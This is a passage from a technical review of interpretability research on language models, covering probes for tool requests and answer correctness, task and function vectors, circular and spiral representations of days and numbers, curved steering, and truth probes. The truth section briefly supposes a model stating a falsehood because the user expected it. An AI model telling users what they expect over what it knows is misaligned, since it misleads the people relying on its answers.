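On the main test, a text-only classifier using short sequences of words and characters got 86.0%, so the wording alone accounts for most of the probes' success. The 220 misleading requests are a better test of whether the probes detect more than wording. One of them mentions a report called "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests looking up live inventory, but the request contains the answer. On this set, the best text-only classifier got 38.6%, about 20 points below the probes.

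However, the probes also lost more than 30 points, and the loss was uneven. On Llama, they were right about the world effect in 97.3% of the requests designed to mislead about it, but about the source in only 72.7% and the transformation in 67.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The evidence that activations encode more than the wording is therefore strong for whether a request would change something, but weaker for its source and transformation.

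The researchers also asked each model to state the three labels, giving it the definitions and four worked examples. The models did 25 to 38 points worse than the probes. On Llama, the probes alone got all three labels right for 29.6% of the requests, and the model's answer alone did so for 3.6%. The paper calls this pattern "structured but silent", meaning the activations contain information the model does not reliably express.

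Some of the gap may arise because the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models saw only four. The labels also follow conventions that take practice to learn. A request to find a hotel counts as "observe" even if the user means to book one, and a fact that can change over time counts as "external" even if the model knows it. On Llama, the gap was 18 points for the source and only 1 point for the world effect. Training the models to state the labels, using the same 1,600 requests, would show how much of the gap remains. The requirements are linearly decodable, but the researchers did not test whether the models use them to choose a tool.

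The researchers also compare the directions of the three Llama probes and find cosine similarities of 0.016, −0.009 and −0.030. This comparison isn't warranted as it stands, because the probes come from layers 14, 7 and 16, which may use different coordinates, and the activations were rescaled separately at each layer before training. Even at a single layer, random directions would give values about this small. The researchers say that the values do not establish that the three properties are independent. They could have compared probes from layer 16 alone with little loss of accuracy, since all three were right on at least 98% of the validation requests there.

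### Vectors that start a task

Research on triggering grew out of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model continues with "slow", although nobody has told it to produce opposites. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues showed that a single activation can carry such a task from one prompt to another. They called it a task vector, and the procedure has three steps:

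1. Run a prompt with several pairs of opposites and record the activation of the last colon at a middle layer.
2. Start a new prompt that has no examples, such as "tall:".
3. At the same layer, replace the activation of the colon with the recorded one and run the remaining layers.

If the model now answers "short", the recorded activation contained enough information to specify the task.

Todd and colleagues (2024) built a similar vector from smaller parts. The attention step in each layer consists of many heads, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. To find the heads that matter, they ran prompts in which they had shuffled the answers to the examples, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) describes the heads they found as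 a small subset in the middle layers. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs $\bar{a}_j$ of these heads:

$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{j \in \text{selected heads}} \bar{a}_j.$$

The researchers then added this vector to the last token's activation in a prompt without examples. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that both kinds of vector are meant to capture the task independently of the examples that specified it.

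These experiments include an intervention that changes what the model does, which *Structured but Silent* lacks. The vector selects a skill that the weights already provide, but doesn't contain the skill itself. A vector of a few thousand numbers can make the model turn "tall" into "short" and "early" into "late" without storing a list of opposites, because the later layers still have to produce the right word.

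*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) later confirmed part of this, finding that the two methods extract similar information about the task. With either method, the vectors that worked came mostly from the colons, where the model is about to answer. A probe at the wrong token could therefore miss a task that the model is about to perform. In the same study, function vectors did not work on Gemma 3 models without examples in the prompt. This failure is weak evidence about the models' skills, since Gemma 3 may encode tasks in a way that the method does not capture.

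The attention heads that contribute to a function vector can also have opposing effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models on two families of rules and found "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy on new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. Some cancellers supported the correct answer in another task. If strong support and strong suppression nearly cancel, a researcher who looked only at the small total effect might conclude that these heads hardly matter.

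Problems that take several steps are a harder case than opposites. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports an experiment that copied single activations from a model's written reasoning into runs where the model had to answer directly. On average, 17% of the activations recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Such an activation might carry an intermediate result rather than a method, so these recoveries don't show that a vector can start a multi-step skill.

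### Predicting success from the question

Some probes evaluate an answer the model has already written, and the section on truth and correct answers covers those. A question-only probe uses the activation at the end of the question, before the answer begins.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained such probes on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer questions from TriviaQA and took the difference between its mean activations on the questions it got right and on those it got wrong. They tested this direction on five other kinds of question and compared it with a classifier that received only a text embedding of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROC over the six models.

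| Test questions | Direction from trivia | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K, word problems in maths | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text-only classifier beat the direction on trivia in five of the six models, so the trivia results alone give no evidence that the activations contain anything about the model's own abilities. The direction did better than the classifier on new kinds of question, and 160 examples were enough for robust results. When a model replied that it didn't know, the question usually had a very low score, lower than questions it tried and failed to answer, so the direction may be closer to confidence than to correctness.

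Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude from the last row that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate directions. But the direction from trivia predicts success on simple sums like "What is 5 plus 2?" about as well as on geography, so numbers alone don't explain the result on GSM8K. GSM8K problems require several steps, and a model may be unable to tell from the question whether it will get them all right.

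A direction trained on one dataset still predicted success on that dataset reasonably well, but often failed on others. Most directions from the smaller datasets were close to perpendicular to each other, except those from cities and notable people, which resembled each other and the direction from trivia. Low cosine similarity is weak evidence on its own, but the failed transfer also suggests that no single direction works for all the datasets, even though whether the model will answer correctly is linearly decodable on each.

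Transfer is also uneven within mathematics. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained question-only probes on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder dataset. The columns give the training set first and the test set second.

| AUROC | MATH to MATH | MATH to GSM8K | GSM8K to GSM8K | GSM8K to MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
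| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

For the Qwen model, a probe trained on either MATH or GSM8K is useful on the other dataset. For the DeepSeek model, the probe trained on MATH is close to chance on GSM8K. The researchers also trained probes on programming problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.84 for a classifier based on word counts. For the DeepSeek model, the word-count classifier did slightly better than the probe, 0.83 against 0.81. The researchers did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code, so we can't tell from these results whether the same direction represents success at both skills.

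### Hard questions and hard questions for this model

A question-only probe receives the same activation every time a model attempts the same question, so it cannot distinguish a lucky attempt from an unlucky one and can only estimate how hard the question is. This estimate would be evidence about the model's capabilities if it reflected how hard the question is for that particular model, rather than difficulty in general, which is a property of the question.

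Lugoloobi and colleagues separated human difficulty from model difficulty using problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, because students' results provide a measure of human difficulty. Their probes read human difficulty from the activations more accurately than the model's own success rate. The Spearman correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rate. Predictions from word counts reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the success rate. In GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty did, which shows that the two kinds of difficulty are not the same.

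Reasoning before answering seems to make success harder to predict. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 with low reasoning to 0.64 with high reasoning, while accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. Much of the drop in AUROC comes from AIME, a set of 30 competition problems. The model failed only two of these with high reasoning, so the AUROC on this set is very unreliable. AUROC did not fall on the 5,000 MATH test problems. The AMC results are better evidence for a decline, with AUROC falling from 0.79 to 0.69 on nearly 3,000 problems.

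For factual questions, much of a model's apparent self-knowledge comes from the question's topic. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) gave only the question to a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to know many facts itself. A classifier trained on the encoder's output predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. The highest value came from ParaRel, where Llama does well in some domains and badly in others. A non-linear probe on Llama's own activations reached 0.89 on the same dataset. When Seo and colleagues put different domains in the training and test sets, the encoder fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70. The probe's lead over the encoder rose from 6 to 13 points, so the test with separate domains reveals more about the model,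 although a developer comparing only total scores would prefer the other test.

A probe can also score well by detecting the year if the easy questions are all about events before the end of a model's training data and the hard ones are about later events. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, therefore added obscure questions about earlier events and compared each probe with the best of four baselines that used features of the prompt. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correct answers beat the best baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, within the noise, and on the obscure questions it did 2.5 points worse.

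The probes on Llama 3.2 3B, however, beat the baselines by 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from TriviaQA and a similar dataset, PopQA. They also kept about 81% of their margin over majority guessing when Kazei tested them on another dataset, while the probes on Qwen and Gemma transferred badly. Size does not explain the difference, because a larger Qwen model did hardly better than the small one. Kazei notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they had answered confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. If that training is the cause, developers may be able to train a general signal of coming success into a model, and some capable models may lack one.

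Agents, which take many steps to complete a task, make it possible to separate difficulty from what happens in a particular attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that never looks at the attempts, and gives every attempt at a task that task's failure rate, gets an AUROC of 0.90 on all 20 attempts:

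$$\frac{81 + \tfrac{1}{2}(9 + 9)}{100} = 0.90.$$

The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 failure-success pairs. In 81 of them, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, and the predictor orders these correctly. In another 18, both come from the same task, so the predictor scores them equally, and each tie counts as half correct. It orders only the remaining pair incorrectly. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5.

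In the larger datasets, over 99.9% of the pairs compared different tasks or different agents. Among attempts by the same agent at the same task, early predictors of failure, including probes on activations, had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55. The signal grew stronger later in the attempt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly compared answers to the same question from Ouro, a model that runs its layers repeatedly. In one version of the analysis, a probe reached 0.655 and a classifier that read the text reached 0.611, a difference that could be due to chance.

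Predicting difficulty is still useful for choosing a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each MATH problem to one of five models or settings, and matched the accuracy of the best one at about 70% lower cost. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that using predictions to decide whether to stop a running agent saves resources only once the AUROC within a task reaches roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

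There is little evidence so far that models use the information about difficulty that probes read. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which steering changed the probe's reading of difficulty but not the length of the model's reasoning. The test used only one steering strength, and an exploratory analysis suggests that difficulty is spread over many directions, so the added vector may have changed only part of what the model responds to.

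## Days, numbers and other concepts that need more than one direction

Difficulty may be only one of many concepts that models spread over several directions. Models can represent a concept in three ways other than as a single direction. First, the concept can fill a subspace. A location on a map, for example, needs one direction for latitude and one for longitude, and almost any combination of the two can occur. Second, the concept can lie on a curve inside a subspace, so that only some combinations occur. Third, the activation can contain the concept in a form that only a non-linear function can read, so no linear probe will find it.

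### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week are the standard example of a curve. Number them from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day $k$ at an angle of $2\pi k/7$ on a circle of radius 1:

$$c_k = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Score of a Wednesday probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
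| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.22 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.90 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | −0.90 |

The first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a probe that uses only this coordinate can't tell them apart. Tilting the probe's direction slightly gives all seven days different scores, but in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. A single threshold could then separate only Monday or Friday from the other six days, because those two are at the ends.

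With both coordinates, a linear probe can recognise every day. The probe for day $j$ uses $c_j$ as its weights, and its score for day $k$ is

$$c_j \cdot c_k = \cos\tfrac{2\pi (k-j)}{7},$$

which is 1 for the right day and at most 0.62 for any other.

Adding $d$ days rotates the point by $2\pi d/7$:

$$c_{k+d} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\frac{2\pi d}{7} & -\sin\frac{2\pi d}{7} \\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7} & \cos\frac{2\pi d}{7} \end{pmatrix} c_k.$$

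Friday plus four days is step 8, which lands on Tuesday, so the circle needs no separate rule for the change of week. No single steering vector can mean "one day later", because the move from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78) and the move from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87).

### How sparse autoencoders found the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. To distinguish these from combinations of simpler features, they call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts, so by this definition a place on a map is two features. Dog breeds, each with its own direction, are their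 example of parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other however they are rotated. On a unit circle, for example, if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0.

To find irreducible features, they used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large learned stock:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz,$$

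where $x$ is the activation, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $z$ has more entries than $x$. Each column of $D$ is one of the directions. Training adjusts $E$ and $D$ to keep $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, with a penalty for every non-zero entry of $z$.

A sparse autoencoder could span the plane of the weekdays with two directions, but most days would then need both. Its sparsity penalty favours learning many directions around the circle, so that each day needs fewer of them. Neighbouring directions then have a high cosine similarity, so Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

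The researchers found groups in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in which the days and the months formed circles in the right order. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days ranked 9th on a combined score for irreducibility, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The researchers could interpret few other groups, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

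### Calendar arithmetic

Engels and colleagues then asked the models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about weekdays and 143 of 144 about months. Mistral 7B got 31 weekday questions and 125 month questions right. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would give, so a model can arrange the days in a circle without being able to calculate with them.

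To test whether the larger models use the circle, the researchers trained a linear probe to read the two coordinates from the activation of the day's token. They replaced these coordinates with those of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. The model can therefore identify the day from the circle alone. Because the intervention averaged out the rest of the activation, it doesn't rule out that the model normally uses other information there too.

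Two further tests suggest that the circle is more than seven separate labels. When the researchers moved the point to positions that no real day occupies, Mistral's answer changed with its angle. The activations for "very early on Monday" also lay towards Sunday, and those for "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday.

How the plane was found also mattered. The plane from a probe trained on layer 8 of Mistral worked slightly better at that layer than the plane from the sparse autoencoder. At layer 6, the same probe's plane had almost no effect, while the autoencoder's plane still worked.

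### Numbers on a spiral

Numbers have a size, which suits a line, and a last digit, which repeats every ten and suits a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models combine the two in a spiral. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and approximated the activation for a number $a$ by a weighted sum of nine functions:

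$$a, \quad \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

In 17 + 25, the 17 is at 0.7 of a turn on the circle with period 10, and the 25 is at 0.5. These add up to 1.2 turns, which is the same position as 2, the last digit of 42. On the circle with period 100, they add up to 0.42 of a turn.

To test the spiral in GPT-J, they changed the first number in a problem, replaced the new number's activation with the spiral's approximation for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. They compared this rise with the rise from inserting the original number's real activation, and with the rise from inserting an approximation that kept only the nine directions along which the activations varied most.

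| Problem | Real activation | Spiral | Nine strongest directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The spiral is the better summary for addition and subtraction, and a spiral fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The original spiral is the worse summary for the last three problems, so the activations probably contain numerical structure that it leaves out.

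Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the spirals of both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the spiral of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. This nearly explains how the model adds, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate where the MLPs perform the central step, which is computing the products, such as $\cos a \cos b$, needed to combine two rotations. The sum's spiral also explains less of the result in Llama than in GPT-J, and models that split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma 2 9B, must need extra steps.

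### Why a line would bend

A model can benefit from bending even a concept as simple as the year. If years lie on a straight line, a linear probe can separate those before 1980 from those after, but it can't pick out the 1980s, because they lie in the middle. Now suppose the activation holds both $z$ and $z^2$, where $z$ is the year, so that the line becomes a parabola. For any year $c$,

$$(z - c)^2 = z^2 - 2cz + c^2$$

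is a weighted sum of the two plus a constant. With $c = 1985$, a threshold of 25 selects the years within five of 1985.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose this as a reason why models represent concepts as curves through more dimensions than the concepts seem to need. In Mistral 7B, they found that the circles of days and months also bend through a third dimension, which two-dimensional plots don't show. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in nearly perfect order, with recent years spaced farther apart. The distances closely match a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year OpenAI released the model.

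Later evidence fits the explanation. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces a probe that learns which functions of a concept can be read from a weighted sum of the model's activations. The probe found functions in Llama 2 7B that roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s for 29,503 songs, films and books, and others that pick out many individual states for places in the United States.

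A circle can also arise from word statistics alone. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. The autoencoder was given no calendar questions, but it put the months in a circle because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. Overlap between directions helps the reconstruction here, although the usual account of superposition treats it as noise. "December" and "Christmas" share part of their directions, so the presence of one makes the other more likely in the reconstruction, which is usually correct. When the researchers gave the autoencoder more dimensions, the months' directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

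Prieto and colleagues contrast this with a network they trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Each pair of numbers occurred only once in its data, so the data had no such correlations. A circle still formed, because the network needed sines and cosines for the calculation. Its accuracy was 94% with only the sine and cosine coordinates intact, and 3% without them. The presence of a circle therefore doesn't show whether a model calculates with it. Word statistics would explain why GPT-2 has calendar circles but can't do calendar arithmetic.

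### Steering along a curve

Ordinary steering moves an activation in a straight line, which takes it off a curve such as the circle of days. If that circle has radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, so no day's probe scores above 0.22 there.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared moving activations in Llama 3.1 8B along a fitted curve with moving them along a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most probable answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along straight lines, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some straight lines, unrelated words together became more probable than any single answer of the right type.

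The researchers also measured distances between the model's answer distributions, again along a fitted curve. These distances correlated more strongly with distances along the activation curve than with straight-line distances between activations. The correlations were 0.99 versus 0.89 for weekdays, and 0.999 versus 0.36 for people's ages.

The straight and curved paths from Monday to Thursday end at the same activation, so the choice of path matters only for steering to a point in between. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's predictions from a normal distribution with mean 300 towards one with mean 500. The straight path made the distribution much too wide by the time its mean reached 500, while the curved path roughly kept its shape. Modell used the curve for time to shift the release years that Llama 2 gave for songs, books and films.

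It is easy to fit a curve to years and weekdays because their order is known. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) learns distances from the model's outputs, so it needs neither labelled prompts nor an assumed shape. On four arithmetic tasks, the method reliably reached the target answer, but it took a more natural path than other methods only when there were few possible answers. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, curvature differs between concepts and curved steering helps most where curvature is high.

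### What no linear probe can read

A linear probe can read days, numbers and years if it may use enough directions. This isn't true of the exclusive or (XOR) of two features, which is 1 when exactly one of them is present. Suppose the activation is $(a, b)$, with each feature 0 or 1. A probe with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and constant $c$ would have to satisfy

$$w_1 + c > 0, \qquad w_2 + c > 0, \qquad c < 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + c < 0.$$

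The first two conditions add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$, but the last two add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c < 0$, so no such probe exists. The colour of an Othello disc is such a concept, since it depends on both who owns the disc and whose turn it is.

A linear probe can't read the XOR of $a$ and $b$ from an activation that is only a sum of one vector for each, however many dimensions the activation has. Some layer has to combine the two features first. A single neuron can do this by computing $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only when both are present. If the model adds $r$ to the residual stream in a direction of its own, a linear probe can read XOR as $a + b - 2r$. A successful probe for XOR therefore shows that the model has combined the features somewhere, but not that it uses the result, since non-linear neurons may produce many such combinations as by-products.

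*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) shows that some trained networks use a code that linear probes can't read. The researchers trained recurrent networks, which compress all their input so far into one vector, to repeat up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. The smallest networks gave a symbol the same direction wherever it occurred and encoded its position by the vector's length, an arrangement the researchers compare to the layers of an onion.

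A toy version has two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and multiplies the second symbol in a sequence by 0.1 before adding it to the first. AB is then (1, 0.1), BA is (0.1, 1) and AA is (1.1, 0). No linear probe can detect that the second symbol is A, because it would have to score BA above AB, which requires $w_2 > w_1$, and AA above AB, which requires $w_1 > w_2$. Decoding in steps works, because the larger coordinate identifies the first symbol, and subtracting 1 from it leaves 0.1 in the coordinate of the second. The trained networks do something similar, since each symbol they output comes back as input and they can then remove it from the vector.

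| Way of changing one symbol | Success, 64 numbers | Success, 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate linear subspace for each position | 0% | 100% |
| Separate linear subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 100% |
| Same direction, length set by position | 87% | 94% |

The large networks have room for a separate subspace for each position. In the small ones, which have 64 dimensions, storing 30 symbols in nine positions this way would take 270 directions, while the onion code needs only 30. Changing the vector lengths also worked in the large networks, which do have linear subspaces, so that result alone doesn't show that a network uses the onion code. The stronger evidence is that linear interventions failed in the small networks, and so did linear and non-linear probes that tried to read all positions at once. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and the code only suits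 tasks that retrieve items in order.

### Larger subspaces and more flexible maps

Most of these counterexamples refute only the claim that every concept has a single direction. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Modell and colleagues write this broader hypothesis as

$$h = \sum_f \rho_f v_f, \qquad v_f \in V_f,$$

where $\rho_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ and $v_f$ is a vector of length 1 that can vary within the feature's subspace $V_f$. If $v_f$ never varies, this is the older hypothesis again.

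The defence works for days, numbers and years, but it weakens the hypothesis. The whole activation space is also a subspace, so the hypothesis rules out little unless the researcher states how many dimensions a concept may take up. The defence also makes cosine similarities harder to interpret. The directions for Monday and Wednesday have a cosine similarity of −0.22 and those for Monday and Thursday −0.90, although all three days belong to one concept.

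Researchers could instead give up linearity and allow any function, but this can make a common test of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm uninformative. In this test, a learned, reversible map translates activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two inputs, translates back, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm passes this test on every network that solves the task, provided that the network meets some conditions, such as keeping all information about the input at each layer.

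In practice, non-linear maps fitted the proposed algorithm perfectly even to Pythia models with random weights, which could not do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only on the fully trained model, which favours linear maps. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. The non-linear maps failed on test sentences with names that were not in their training data.

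## Truth and correct answers

Researchers who probe a model for truth may be looking for any of three properties: whether a statement is true, whether the model's own answer is correct, or whether the model is telling the user what they expect to hear. Suppose a model tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The statement is false regardless of who makes it, and the model's answer is incorrect. If the model learned the wrong fact, its activations may not reflect the error. Or it may have learned that the capital is Canberra and said "Sydney" because the user expected to hear it. Probes for these three properties may therefore need different directions.

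Kazei gives a reason to expect probes to work less well for correctness than for refusal. The model computes whether to refuse a question, so some activation must encode the result. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the answer, and the model need not represent it at all.

### A direction for true statements

In early work on reading truth from activations, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on labelled statements. Burns and colleagues used no labels. They added "True" or "False" to each statement and looked for a direction along which the two versions got opposite readings. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, using LLaMA 30B according to their summary, *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*. They found that the methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". For example, classifiers trained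 on affirmative statements did not work on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that such methods were unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the question using simpler data and the LLaMA-2 models. They filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]" and "x is larger than y", and made versions with "not". They chose facts that the models had very likely learned, so that a probe's failure would not simply reflect missing knowledge.

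To find where a model stores the truth of a statement, Marks and Tegmark gave it two correctly labelled examples, then asked it to label the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They copied in activations, one at a time, from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", and measured how far each copy moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The activations that mattered were at the city's name, at the end of the statement and just before the answer. They trained their probes on the activation at the statement's full stop. Copying a whole activation shows where the information is, but does not isolate a direction.

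One of their transfer results is especially hard to explain unless the models represent something like truth. They trained a difference-of-means probe on statements about cities and their negations, then tested it on negated statements about what Spanish words mean. It classified 96% correctly in LLaMA-2-13B and 99% in LLaMA-2-70B. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later found that a simple text classifier trained on the same statements got 50%, so the wording doesn't account for the result. A preference for probable text doesn't account for it either. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. Among the negated translation statements, truth and the model's log-probability had a correlation of −0.89, so a probe that labelled probable text as true would have got most of them wrong.

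Other transfers failed. A direction derived from "larger than" statements classified 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model. Guessing would give 50%. The text classifier got none right, because any pair of numbers that makes "larger than" true makes "smaller than" false. The 13B model's direction therefore behaved much as if it depended on the numbers but not on which comparison the statement made.

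*Truth Is Universal* (2024) attributes the failures of truth probes under negation to a two-dimensional truth subspace, and reports a classifier that distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses more realistic data, medical questions, and finds that negation and a change of dataset still break truth probes, although a change of linguistic register mostly does not.

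### Why transfer can fail although a shared direction exists

Marks and Tegmark attribute the failures under negation to a second feature, how closely the terms in a statement are associated. A close association, such as that between "Paris" and "France", correlates with truth in affirmative statements but with falsehood in negated ones.

A small model shows what this does to a probe. Let the activation be $(t, a)$, where $t$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $a$ measures association. For affirmative statements $a = st$, and for negated ones $a = -st$, where $s$ is the strength of association relative to truth. The difference of means on affirmative statements then points along $(1, s)$, and logistic regression would choose the same direction. Its score for a negated statement is

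$$(1, s) \cdot (t, -st) = (1 - s^2)\,t.$$

| Strength of association, s | Cosine similarity of the affirmative and negated directions | AUROC of the affirmative direction on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 |

In every row, the direction (1, 0) separates true from false statements perfectly in both datasets. Neither dataset alone is enough to identify this direction, but the difference of means on an equal mixture of the two gives it exactly. A probe that fails to transfer therefore relied on something that did not carry over, but the model may still have a shared direction.

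The three rows also resemble the patterns Marks and Tegmark saw when they plotted activations. In the early layers of the 13B model, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction, and their negations separated in the opposite direction. The two directions were perpendicular in the middle layers and aligned in later layers. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but in a common direction in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark interpret these patterns to mean that deeper layers and larger models represent increasingly abstract concepts. They inferred the association feature from the patterns and did not isolate it, so another feature that reverses under negation could also explain the patterns.

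### Correct answers on seven datasets

In 2025, Azizian and colleagues asked whether models represent the correctness of their own answers along the same direction across datasets. They used three models and seven datasets. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA mostly test factual recall, GSM8K and SVAMP contain maths word problems, BioASQ covers biology, and SQuAD contains questions about a given passage. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on activations at the end of the answer to distinguish correct from incorrect answers.

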